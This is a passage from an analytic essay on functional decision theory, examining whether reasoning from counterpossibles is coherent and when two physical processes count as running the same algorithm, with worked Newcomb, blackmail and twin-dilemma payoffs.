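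In 2022 a reader named James objected that Schwarz had FDT's advice wrong. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people unconditionally, an FDT agent will pay any demand below a threshold that can be calculated exactly. Schwarz agreed, but replied that an FDT agent would still refuse to pay even $1 to some possible blackmailer who is reliable but not perfect. Both are right, but if ruin costs $1,000,000, the agent should refuse to pay $1 only if people who would pay receive threats more than a million times as often as people who would refuse. Schwarz's example therefore requires a far more reliable predictor than the one in Newcomb's problem, and an agent who is almost certain that she faces one.

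## Can one reason from the supposition that a function had a different output?

Schwarz advised FDT's defenders to have the agent suppose that FDT has a different output, which is impossible for a mathematical function. If Fiona's decision function returns one-boxing on a certain input, then, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, it does so "of logical necessity", and there is no possible world in which it returns two-boxing on that input. To compare her options, she has to suppose each output in turn, and at most one of these suppositions is possible.

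The conditionals that an FDT agent relies on are therefore counterpossibles, and her choice depends on which of them she accepts.

### When every counterpossible is true

The standard account of conditionals, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most like ours in which she strikes it. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the account counts the conditional as true whatever its second half is. On this account, "If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, a working calculator would show 3159" and "If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, a working calculator would show a picture of a cat" are both true.

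FDT can't work on this view, as the following calculation (original to this report) illustrates. Suppose that Fiona's function returns one-boxing, which is worth the usual $990,000. Two-boxing is then impossible, so every conditional that supposes she two-boxes is true. Each of the four outcomes (one box or two, with box B full or empty) therefore gets a probability of 1, and the formula for expected utility adds up their values to $0 + $1,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 = $2,002,000. So she should two-box. But if her function returned two-boxing, that option would be worth $11,000 and one-boxing would be worth $2,002,000, so the option she isn't going to take always has the higher expected utility.

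### Worlds in which arithmetic fails

Other philosophers add impossible worlds, in which false sums or even contradictions are true. A counterpossible is then true if, in the nearest worlds where its first half is true, possible or not, its second half is true as well. This lets us accept the conditional about 3159 and reject the one about the cat. Fiona can say that box B would probably be empty if her function returned two-boxing, and deny that it would probably be full.

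This view allows FDT's answers, but it turns the judgment about dependence into one about similarity, because someone still has to decide which impossible worlds are nearest to the actual one. In one impossible world, Fiona's function returns two-boxing and so does the predictor's rough model of her. In another, her function returns two-boxing and the model still returns one-boxing. Whether someone draws the arrow from her function to the prediction depends on whether they rank the first world nearer than the second.

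MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the most natural judgments of similarity would ruin the theory. He tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so either mathematics as a whole is very different there, or a contradiction makes every mathematical statement true. Either way, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. If Fiona used such a world to evaluate the option she doesn't take, she would approve of whatever her function returned, including two-boxing for $11,000, because the alternative would always be worthless.

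A defender of FDT could borrow an idea that Lewis applied to ordinary conditionals. When we imagine someone striking a match in a deterministic world, we allow a small violation of natural law shortly before the strike rather than changing the whole history of the universe. Fiona could likewise allow a small violation of mathematics that changes her function's output but leaves the electrons and the rest of arithmetic unchanged. This is a reasonable reply to MacAskill, but Fiona has to decide how far the violation extends. If it affects only her own brain, the prediction stays the same and she two-boxes, but if it affects everything that computes her function, the prediction changes too.

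### Proofs, probabilities and other problems

Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he gives several reasons to think that one would be hard to find.

Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove a theorem by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add one, and derive a prime larger than the largest. Schwarz points out that they accept anything they can derive from the supposition, even an explicit contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If 7336, the real sum of 6288 and 1048, were equal to 3159, then subtracting 3159 from both sides would give 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 would give 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million would give 1,000,000 = 0, so a full box would be worth the same as an empty one. Schwarz says that FDT is doomed if its suppositions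 work like this. If FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician can stop at the first contradiction, because she only wants to show that her supposition is false. Fiona wants to keep her supposition, so she has to stop drawing consequences before she reaches a contradiction, and she has no rule for where to stop.

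Even if she stops in time, her probabilities may be incoherent. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she imagines a different output, since otherwise she would be unsure whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic entails that her function doesn't have that output. She is then certain of arithmetic and also certain that something it entails is false, which violates the laws of probability.

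This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares use Joyce's representation theorem to justify maximizing expected utility in FDT. They argue that the theorem covers FDT because FDT differs from CDT only in its constraints on hypotheticals, which Joyce left open. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes an agent's probabilities are still coherent after she supposes something. If he is right, FDT can still include the rule of maximizing expected utility, but its defenders can't use Joyce's theorem to justify that rule.

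Equation (4) avoids some of this trouble by leaving most of mathematics out of the graph. In Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem, Pearl's "do" operator gives coherent probabilities to every combination of values. Suppose we add a variable for the last step of her calculation, in which she compares $990,000 with $11,000. When she sets the output to two-boxing, she erases the arrow from the comparison to the output, and so imagines a function that computes a higher value for one-boxing but returns two-boxing. The probabilities are still coherent, but only because the model does not exclude mathematically impossible combinations.

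Schwarz also worries about how general the supposition is. If we suppose that someone strikes a match at noon, we can roughly hold the morning fixed and work out what would happen in the afternoon. But "FDT returns two-boxing on this input" has no date or location, so there are no earlier events to hold fixed. He says we have no good models for supposing general statements of this kind, even ones that could be true.

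It is also unclear whether the function's outputs on other inputs stay the same. Suppose someone offers Fiona a free $10, and she will also face Newcomb's problem. If she imagines that a function that outputs "take the $10" would also take the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, taking the $10 seems to cost her $979,000, so she declines it. Schwarz warns that FDT could in this way recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

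In equation (4), each input has its own variable, but the modeller has to judge whether an arrow should connect any two of them. Hardly anyone would draw one between the $10 and Newcomb's problem. The judgment is harder for two Newcomb problems that differ only in the color of the boxes, because a function that takes one box when they are red and two when they are blue would be very strange.

### Open conjectures and known falsehoods

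Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction.

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. It was still unproved in early September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 had just proved the best result so far, that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 186. For all a mathematician knew at that point, the conjecture might have been false, so she could ask what would follow if it were without supposing anything she knew to be impossible. She could give its falsehood some probability and work out what else she would believe in that case.

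The Riemann hypothesis, the other conjecture in Yudkowsky and Soares's illustration, was still unproved when they wrote. It concerns how closely the distribution of the primes follows its expected pattern. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recounts that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. The next day it passed the checks of the organisations behind Lean, the system in which Alpöge wrote it.

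Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, a mathematician could use her probabilities to estimate how likely the twin prime conjecture would be if the hypothesis were false. Now that she knows the hypothesis is true, she assigns no probability to its being false. She can remember what she would have answered in October, or she can combine the supposition with the proof and derive a contradiction. Neither lets her work out what the primes would be like if a theorem about them were false.

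The reply has some force while Fiona is still calculating, because she doesn't yet know what her function returns and can treat its output as a mathematician treats an open conjecture. But if she only conditions on each output, she takes every correlation into account, including the one with the two-boxing gene, and FDT becomes a version of EDT, as Bentham's Bulldog objected.

She may also already know what her function outputs. If a predictor can work out from her reasoning that she one-boxes, so can she. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect her to answer questions about outputs she didn't give. In XOR blackmail, they imagine asking her what would have happened if she had paid, and she replies that the predictor would have predicted differently and wouldn't have sent the letter. By then she knows that her function returned "refuse", so she is like a mathematician who supposes that a theorem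 is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to everyday reasoning, in which people have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them and to think about how their actions affect other people's predictions. People do have this ability, but they may use it without supposing mathematical falsehoods. Someone who thinks "If I were the type to pay, he would have threatened me" is imagining that she had a different character, which could have been true.

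### Does CDT imagine the impossible too?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mainly about how a prediction would change. This restriction doesn't help with proofs by contradiction, because a single false equation is enough to derive any statement. It helps more with impossible worlds, since a modeller would have to rank only a few of them. But those few include the ones people disagree about, such as worlds in which a rough model of the agent does or doesn't change along with her.

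Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT agents imagine impossibilities. Carl, their fictional CDT agent, faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He says he would have left with nothing if he had taken only box B, so he is imagining a perfect predictor making a mistake.

One of their examples is Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper popularized. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death predicts perfectly, so he will be waiting in Damascus if the man stays and in Aleppo if he flees. Fleeing costs $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent imagines Death's appointment book changing with her decision, so she expects to die either way and stays to save the $1,000. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, imagines that Death's location is fixed. If he expects to stay, he wants to flee, and if he expects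 to flee, he wants to stay. He would even refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave him a 50% chance of escaping Death, because in his hypotheticals his chances are already at least that good.

Carl's behavior is a serious objection to CDT, but what he imagines is less impossible than what Fiona imagines. He imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake, which the story rules out but logic doesn't. A calculator can similarly show the wrong answer to a sum, even though the sum itself has only one answer. Carl can therefore imagine the mistake without having to conclude that 1 = 0, and his probabilities remain coherent. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is right 99% of the time, he imagines the kind of mistake that the predictor sometimes makes. Fiona's supposition is logically impossible however reliable the predictor is.

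In a comment beneath MacAskill's essay, Demski notes that EDT has a related problem when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. An agent that has proved it will take one box gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so it can't condition on two-boxing. Demski also thinks that UDT achieves much of what FDT's supporters want without counterpossibles, at least in single-player games whose rules specify what each policy leads to. He concedes that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logical facts. Such uncertainty, he says, makes expected utility unclear in the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares focused on.

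### Supposing something possible instead

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant of FDT, called FDT′, that was meant to avoid counterpossibles. Its agent imagines using a different decision function, but in Newcomb's problem the contents of box B stay the same in the scenario she imagines, because the predictor based its prediction on her actual function.

This is a good reason to reject FDT′ if the agent imagines switching functions in front of the boxes. But she could instead imagine that she had always used the other function. The predictor would then have studied an agent who used that function and filled box B accordingly. This scenario is possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider it when they reject FDT′.

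Schwarz proposes a similar supposition that is contingent: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A. They may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that should matter. Nobody can derive 1 = 0 from this supposition, ordinary probabilities can represent it, and it concerns one person facing one choice.

It can also lead to different advice. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might well never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, he doesn't have to imagine that his father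 chose differently, and he can stay childless. Most people would probably prefer this advice.

FDT's supporters would like the results less in a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason alike. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent cooperates. But suppose the twins live at opposite ends of the universe and came to reason alike independently, like the humans and aliens who built the two calculators. If one twin imagines being a different kind of agent, she has no causal reason to imagine any change in the other. The other twin is then equally likely to cooperate in both hypotheticals, so defecting is worth $1,000 more.

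She could suppose that she and her twin are both a different kind of agent, but then she has stipulated that the twin changes with her. Schwarz's supposition works best when the predictor has examined the agent, because her character then causally influences the prediction. It has trouble with dependence that has no causal basis, which is the kind FDT adds to CDT.

### Whichever algorithm she has

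Kocurek develops the contingent approach further in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He favors CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of discussion and asks whether counterpossibles are an obstacle to the theory. He argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles, and that the problem is solvable for those that do.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in "my decision algorithm". If a woman has seven coins in her purse, the number of coins there could have been eight, although the number seven could not have been eight. Similarly, on what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, "my decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent has in the situation she is imagining. She could have had a different algorithm, so "My decision algorithm returns two-boxing" is possible even if it is false. The sentence is impossible only on the *de re* reading,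 where the phrase always refers to the function she actually has. Kocurek notes that FDT is formulated in the *de re* way.

He thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to support one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion and staying in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's algorithm is a common cause of her decision and the prediction, if the predictor has some reliable sign of how her algorithm behaves. In the smoking lesion, her algorithm neither causes nor explains a lesion that she has had since birth, so imagining a different algorithm leaves the lesion as it was. The agent must also hold fixed whatever gave her that algorithm. Otherwise, if the lesion influenced how people reason, imagining a different algorithm might mean imagining that she had no lesion.

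An agent is forced back to counterpossibles only if she meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. In simplified notation:

P(D = d ‖ D returns *a*) = P(D = d ‖ d returns *a*) = 1

Here D is whichever algorithm she has in the imagined situation, d is the function she actually has, and the double bar means "on the supposition that". The condition is that she remains certain she has d both when she supposes that her algorithm, whatever it is, returns *a* and when she supposes that d itself returns *a*. If this condition holds, the *de dicto* and *de re* readings are equivalent, given some modest further assumptions.

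Few people know which function describes their decision-making. Kocurek suggests that the condition might hold for someone who has learned this from years of therapy or from brain scans, or for a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. It might also hold for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and work on FDT began with such agents in mind.

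But self-knowledge isn't enough to establish Counterfactual Robustness. Someone who knows she has seven coins can still suppose that she has eight, and a program that has read its own code can suppose that its programmers wrote something else. Kocurek notes that the condition also conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. By that principle, an agent who supposes that her algorithm returns two-boxing should imagine having a different algorithm before she imagines a mathematical impossibility.

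For agents who do meet the condition, Kocurek replies to Schwarz's worry about coherence. He considers an intuitionist logician, who doesn't accept that "A or not A" is always true and may give it a probability below 1. This seems to break the laws of probability, but the logician's "not" has a different meaning from the "not" in the theorist's statement of those laws. If the theorist uses a separate symbol for each meaning, she can describe the logician's beliefs accurately and still treat them as coherent. She can do the same for an agent who supposes something impossible.

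On this approach, which Kocurek developed with Ethan Jerzak, supposing an impossibility means changing how one interprets the words that express it. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 3159 might consider an interpretation of "+" on which the sentence is true. To evaluate a counterpossible, she looks at pairs of an interpretation and a world in which its first half is true, and checks whether its second half is also true there. This doesn't require impossible worlds. She also can't derive 1 = 0 in the usual way, because the reinterpreted sentence no longer has its usual consequences.

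This may answer the worry about coherence, but it doesn't tell Fiona what to imagine. Reinterpreting a word doesn't change what is in box B, so she also needs to choose a world to go with the new interpretation. She could pair "my function returns two-boxing" with a world in which box B is empty or one in which it is full. Kocurek says that agents consider only a few reasonable interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable. He admits that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" in a sense, and he doesn't use the approach to derive a verdict in any particular case.

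Fiona might try to settle the matter by applying the new interpretation everywhere, but she would first have to know whether the predictor's model computes the function she calls "my function". If it does, the model also returns two-boxing under the new interpretation, and box B is probably empty. If it computes a different function that usually agrees with hers, reinterpreting the name of her function doesn't change what the model returns.

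## When do two processes count as running the same algorithm?

An FDT agent imagines the prediction changing with her decision if the predictor's model computes her decision function or represents it closely enough. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence as a link between implementations of the same mathematical function. To decide whether the prediction depends on the decision in this way, the modeller therefore has to know whether a brain implements the same function as a predictor's computer or a page of notes.

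Calling two processes "the same" can mean that they compute the same function or that they run the same algorithm. A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, whereas an algorithm is a method of getting from one to the other. Two programs that put a list in alphabetical order compute the same function, even if one swaps neighbouring words and the other keeps splitting the list in two. FDT's equation refers to a function, but its creators and critics often write "algorithm". Neither is a physical object, so the modeller also has to decide which function or algorithm a particular machine or brain carries out.

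### The foreign calculator

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land. They are identical except that the foreign one shows positive answers with a minus sign and negative answers without one. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

If the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign calculator's country, that calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But people there may write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right, because there are just two physical processes, and what they compute depends on how someone reads the display.

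He concludes that FDT gives no definite advice even when the predictor simulates the agent. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how its symbols are interpreted, and under FDT she should take one box if it does and both boxes if it runs a different one.

This conclusion is too quick. Suppose a simulation of Fiona ends by lighting a green lamp for one-boxing or a red lamp for two-boxing, and the predictor fills box B if the lamp is green. Someone could decide to read green as "two boxes", but the million would still come with the green lamp. Now suppose a wiring fault swaps the colors, and the predictor notices and fills the box on red instead. The predictions are as accurate as before, and Fiona has as much reason as before to draw the arrow. She needs to know whether a different decision would have gone with a different lamp, and the meaning of the colors doesn't affect that.

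But the calculators illustrate a more general problem. People can describe any physical process in many ways, and a process that has nothing to do with Fiona might match her algorithm under one of those descriptions.

### A word processor in the Berlin Wall

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study, from concrete computation in brains and machines. The mathematical theory doesn't cover how the two are related, so philosophers have tried to work out when a physical system implements a computation.

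The simplest proposal is that a physical system runs a computation whenever someone can map the computation onto the system's states. Suppose that a program goes through steps A, B, A and C in four seconds. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different state each second. If we map its first and third states to A, its second to B and its fourth to C, the rock counts as having run the program. A similar mapping exists for almost any program and almost any object. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall that implements Microsoft Word, and notes that virtually everyone in the field rejects this result because it trivializes the claim that a physical system computes something.

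One repair is to require that the mapping also hold for inputs the system didn't receive. A working calculator that shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 would have shown 4 for 2 + 2, whereas the mapping for the rock covers only what happened during the four seconds. This requirement rules out the claim that the wall runs a word processor, although critics object that every deterministic system would still compute some function.

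Other philosophers want stricter conditions. Matthias Scheutz, quoted in the annotated bibliography *When Do Physical Systems Compute?*, argued in 2001 that a one-to-one match between physical and computational states can't define implementation. He proposed bisimulation instead, a relation in which each step that either system can take has a counterpart in the other. Neal G. Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's recent book *The Physical Signature of Computation* is about what distinguishes a laptop or a brain from a bucket of water, a distinction that Kersten (2026) remarks in a review is harder to justify than one might expect. According to *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, the book defends a "robust mapping account", on which computation is much less common than the loosest theories imply.

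MacAskill uses this literature to argue against FDT. If the process underlying some part of the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm, then when Fiona imagines her function returning a different output, she also has to imagine a different economy. This could change the value of her options for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

For example, suppose one way of labelling the economy's states pairs two-boxing with a boom that would add $2,000,000 to her savings. Two-boxing would then be worth $2,011,000 to her, and she would take both boxes. If someone swapped the labels, one-boxing would go with the boom instead. A loose criterion allows both labellings, so it gives her two incompatible graphs. (The figures are the present author's.)

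The stricter accounts give FDT's defenders a good reply. To match Fiona's function, the economy would have to respond to every problem she might face as she would, and there is no reason to think that any part of it does. But this standard also excludes most predictors. A page of notes about Fiona might let someone predict whether she takes one box, but not what she would do in a prisoner's dilemma. If the modeller requires a match only on the one problem Fiona faces, there is one input and two possible outputs, so a tossed coin has an even chance of matching her. A useful criterion has to count a prediction made from the notes as a match without also counting the coin toss.

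### From a common cause to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that any line FDT draws between predictors and mere correlations will be arbitrary. He starts with a physical process, S, which is like the smoking lesion. S tends to make people one-box and also affects whether there is money in box B. There is no predictor, so FDT recommends two-boxing. He then supposes that S affects the money through another agent, who examines S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and fills that person's box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will now recommend one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. He asks why the agent's involvement should matter so much. There are also cases in between, such as an agent who understands only part of what she is doing, or none of it, and FDT must change its verdict somewhere among them.

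FDT's defenders can reject this. An agent who only inspects S is like the gene predictor, however well she understands what she is doing, so an FDT agent can take both boxes.

MacAskill's other version, in which S itself changes, is harder to answer. In each successive case S is slightly more complicated and agent-like, until it is a full predictor. FDT recommends two-boxing at the beginning of the series and one-boxing at the end, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation.

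Any theory that compares two acts will change its recommendation at some point. An EDT agent switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But the two acts are worth almost the same to her near that point, so a small mistake about the predictor costs her little. If FDT uses a yes-or-no test for whether two processes run the same algorithm, the change is abrupt, and two-boxing can go from being $1,000 better in one case to $979,000 worse in the next.

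The jump disappears if dependence is a matter of degree. Let *d* be how much more likely box B is to be full when Fiona sets her function's output to one-boxing than when she sets it to two-boxing. By the present author's calculation, one-boxing is better by *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. For the process at the start of the series *d* is 0, and for the usual predictor it is 0.98. If *d* rises gradually, the verdict changes at *d* = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good, so FDT is no more discontinuous than EDT.

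But then the modeller needs a value of *d* for every intermediate predictor in the series. She can't use the observed correlation between choices and money, because that could be the same in every case.

### Brothers, near-copies and twins

The same problem arises with agents who are similar but not identical. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing a person's algorithm would also change their brother's or that of an almost exact copy, and whether changing the algorithm of an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 would change the next version's. To answer, FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are. The measure should ignore irrelevant similarities, such as liking the same jokes. It also can't just be the correlation between the agents' decisions, because FDT would then become a version of EDT. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that anything else could provide a uniquely correct measure.

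EDT doesn't need a criterion for when two processes run the same algorithm. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that a player in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes it more likely that the opponent will cooperate too. An EDT agent can estimate from experience how often people like her make the same choice as she does, but an FDT agent has to know whether they would have chosen differently if her function had returned something else.

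One could avoid the question by counting only exact copies as running the same algorithm. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* calls the resulting theory "Self-FDT", because agents that follow it cooperate reliably only with agents that have the same source code. Some games let players submit programs that can read one another's code. In such a game, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself needs no judgment about similarity, but it defects against an opponent whose code contains one extra blank line.

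Looser tests of the text have the opposite fault of accepting programs that may behave differently. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". A program could include the string and defect anyway. Filan says this approach doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it, but that such tricks can be better than nothing when computing power is scarce.

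Even agents who all follow FDT may not compute the same function. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 agents with serial numbers from 1 to 1,000. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, every non-volunteer gets $1,000,000. An FDT agent who compares policies without using her own number finds 1,000 equally good ones, each with a different volunteer. If all the agents break the tie the same way, one pays $1 and the other 999 each get $1,000,000.

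But FDT doesn't specify how to break ties. Suppose that agent 1 favors the policy in which the highest-numbered agent volunteers, agent 1,000 favors the one in which the lowest-numbered agent does, and everyone else favors one of these two policies. Then nobody volunteers and nobody gets anything. These agents might agree on every problem that has a single best answer, but they can't rely on one another here.

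Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox about duplicates. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until the game began. The duplicate defects. If the agent also defects, the two seem to run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she should have defected. She doesn't know what her duplicate does, but the puzzle is about what she really has most reason to do.

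If two functions are the same only when they agree on every input, the agent's present choice helps determine which function she computes, because that choice is one of the outputs. This problem is easier to avoid if sameness depends on the mechanism, which the duplicates shared before either of them chose. But then two programs that sort the same list by different methods count as different.

### An equivalence that someone can build

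The strongest reply to these objections is *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026. It concedes that FDT, as its authors state it, relies on counterpossibles and an undefined notion of sameness. It doesn't try to define when two algorithms are really the same, and instead treats them as equivalent if someone can construct the equivalence. Its agent decides in four steps:

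1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it.
2. She searches for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process. The post calls such a match an isomorphism.
3. For each match, she finds the best way to decide, assuming that her choice also sets what the matching process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, she assumes that the world ignores her choice, as CDT would.
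4. If the best result beats CDT's, she acts on it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

An isomorphism is a way of relabelling the inputs and outputs of one function so that they become those of another. If *f* and *g* are the functions and φ is a reversible relabelling, the requirement is

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input *x* that the relabelling covers. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs. The ordinary calculator turns 6288 + 1048 into 7336, φ turns that into −7336, and the foreign calculator shows −7336. The two are isomorphic whatever the minus sign means, so the agent doesn't need to know how people in the foreign land read it.

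The relabelling doesn't have to cover everything. One calculator might have a key that the other lacks, and smashing the first on the floor has no counterpart in the second. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself only needs to know that they will both cooperate or both defect.

The agent also has to be able to exploit the match, which means understanding it well enough to see how changing her decision would affect what she gets. In the post, this requirement answers the example of the economy. Some match between a brain and the US economy may exist in the abstract, but nobody has proposed a plausible one that an agent could use.

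To find matches, the agent uses methods that people already use to judge whether two processes compute the same function. The post ranks them roughly from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and least certain:

- recognizing an exact or nearly exact copy, or a faithful simulation;
- recognizing the same code on different machines, while watching for hardware faults and differences in timing;
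- recognizing different programs that do the same task, such as two sorting methods;
- finding a partial match in behavior, as with thermostats from rival firms that both switch on the heating below a set temperature;
- feeding both processes many inputs and looking for one on which they differ;
- checking a predictor's record, including with randomized trials.

According to the post, these methods haven't failed if they find no match, because there may be one that the agent can't find. If she assumed she could always find a match, she could run into contradictions, for example when a match exists only if she fails to find it.

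The familiar cases then come out as follows:

| Case | Usable match | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor simulates the agent | The simulation | Take one box |
| A predictor checks for a gene | None | Take both boxes |
| The smoking lesion | None | Smoke |
| A prisoner's dilemma against a copy | The copy's decision | Cooperate |

The post accepts that the advice still switches as predictors become more sophisticated. On its account, the switch occurs where a usable match appears, and there can be more than one switch. For example, an agent who can detect whether she is inside the predictor's simulation should take one box inside it and both boxes outside it, which gets her $1,001,000.

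This is a reasonable answer to MacAskill, because the physical change at the switch gives the agent something new to use. It works less well for an intermediate case in the post, in which the predictor is a perceptive person with a good instinct for who will take one box. The post says there is a real connection between the agent's decision process and this person's prediction, but that the agent should usually take both boxes. If the person is right 60% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and the connection accounts for all of that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. The advice makes sense only if most of the accuracy comes from something other than the connection, such as a general impression of the agent's character, and the agent has to judge whether it does.

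### What the tests leave to common sense

The post's definition makes one judgment unnecessary, since nobody has to decide what the foreign minus sign means. It also gives people who disagree about a match something to test. If someone raises the amount in the transparent box to $2,000,000, any agent who wants money will take both boxes. A good simulation of her will do the same, but her genes won't change, so a predictor who looks only at a gene will keep making the old predictions.

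Passing such tests doesn't establish dependence, though. Suppose a predictor uses a printed table, based on a survey, of what most people choose for various amounts in the two boxes, and Fiona's choices agree with the table for every pair of amounts anyone tries. By the post's standard for testing, her function and the table count provisionally as isomorphic, so in step 3 she assumes that her choice also sets the entry in the table. But the table only records other people's answers. If it would have been the same whatever her function returned, she should take both boxes.

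A stricter definition that required a counterpart for each step of Fiona's reasoning, as bisimulation does, would exclude the table, because looking up an entry involves no such steps. But it would also distinguish two sorting programs that reach the same result by different steps, and those are meant to count as equivalent in the post.

One of the post's examples raises the same difficulty. It suggests that two negotiators from the same culture may respond similarly to a low offer. Their shared upbringing explains this, much as a gene explains both a person's choice and the prediction in the gene case. The post rejects the gene because we would need to see it change depending on the agent's decision. By that standard, a simulation that finished yesterday would fail, and so should the negotiators, since nobody has seen one of them change his response because the other decided differently.

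The tests can show that two processes agree over a range of inputs. In step 3, the agent assumes that they would still agree if she returned a different output on her actual input. That assumption is the dependence judgment, and none of the listed methods tests it directly.

For cases outside simple models, the post relies on "human reasoning and trained common sense", and describes the search for useful matches as a task of unlimited complexity. CDT also relies on common sense to work out what causes what. But the post also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find matches will "legitimately decide differently". Two agents with the same preferences could face the same simulator, and only one might recognize the simulation. That agent would take one box and probably get $1 million, while the other would take both and probably get $1,000, yet the theory would approve of both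 choices.

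## Has any test or formal procedure replaced the judgment?

*Pragmatic FDT* leaves the search for matching algorithms to trained common sense. Several other proposals aim for a firmer method. To replace the dependence judgment, any of them would have to find the arrows of dependence from a description that doesn't already contain them, and those arrows would have to lead an agent to take one box, smoke and refuse blackmail.

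### Paying to be bound

A CDT agent would commit, before the prediction is made, to taking one box, but she would not commit, before the cancer spreads, to giving up smoking. Yudkowsky used this contrast in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from it that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision.

They use the contrast only to show a difference, but we could turn it into a test. The modeller would draw an arrow from the decision function to an event if a CDT agent could change that event by binding herself beforehand. This test needs only a causal graph, which people know how to check.

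The test does well on the standard cases. Being bound to one-box raises the CDT agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. Being bound not to smoke would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing whether she has the lesion. In mechanical blackmail, she would pay up to $1,000 to be bound to refuse. In XOR blackmail, a commitment changes whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If a predictor only checks her genes, a commitment doesn't change the prediction, so the test omits the arrow.

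But the test finds these arrows by looking for causes. Every CDT agent accepts that a commitment made on Monday causes a different prediction on Tuesday, but she still takes both boxes on Wednesday if nobody offered to bind her on Monday. FDT needs a further argument that she should now act as if she had made the commitment.

The result also depends on when the offer comes. Suppose the predictor looks at the agent's choices in ten earlier games. A commitment changes the prediction if the agent makes it before the first game, but not if the agent makes it after the tenth. The test doesn't specify a time, so the modeller has to pick one.

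The test fails for the twins at opposite ends of the universe. Binding one twin to cooperate costs her $1,000 and has no effect on the other, so the test yields no arrow, but Yudkowsky and Soares want her to cooperate.

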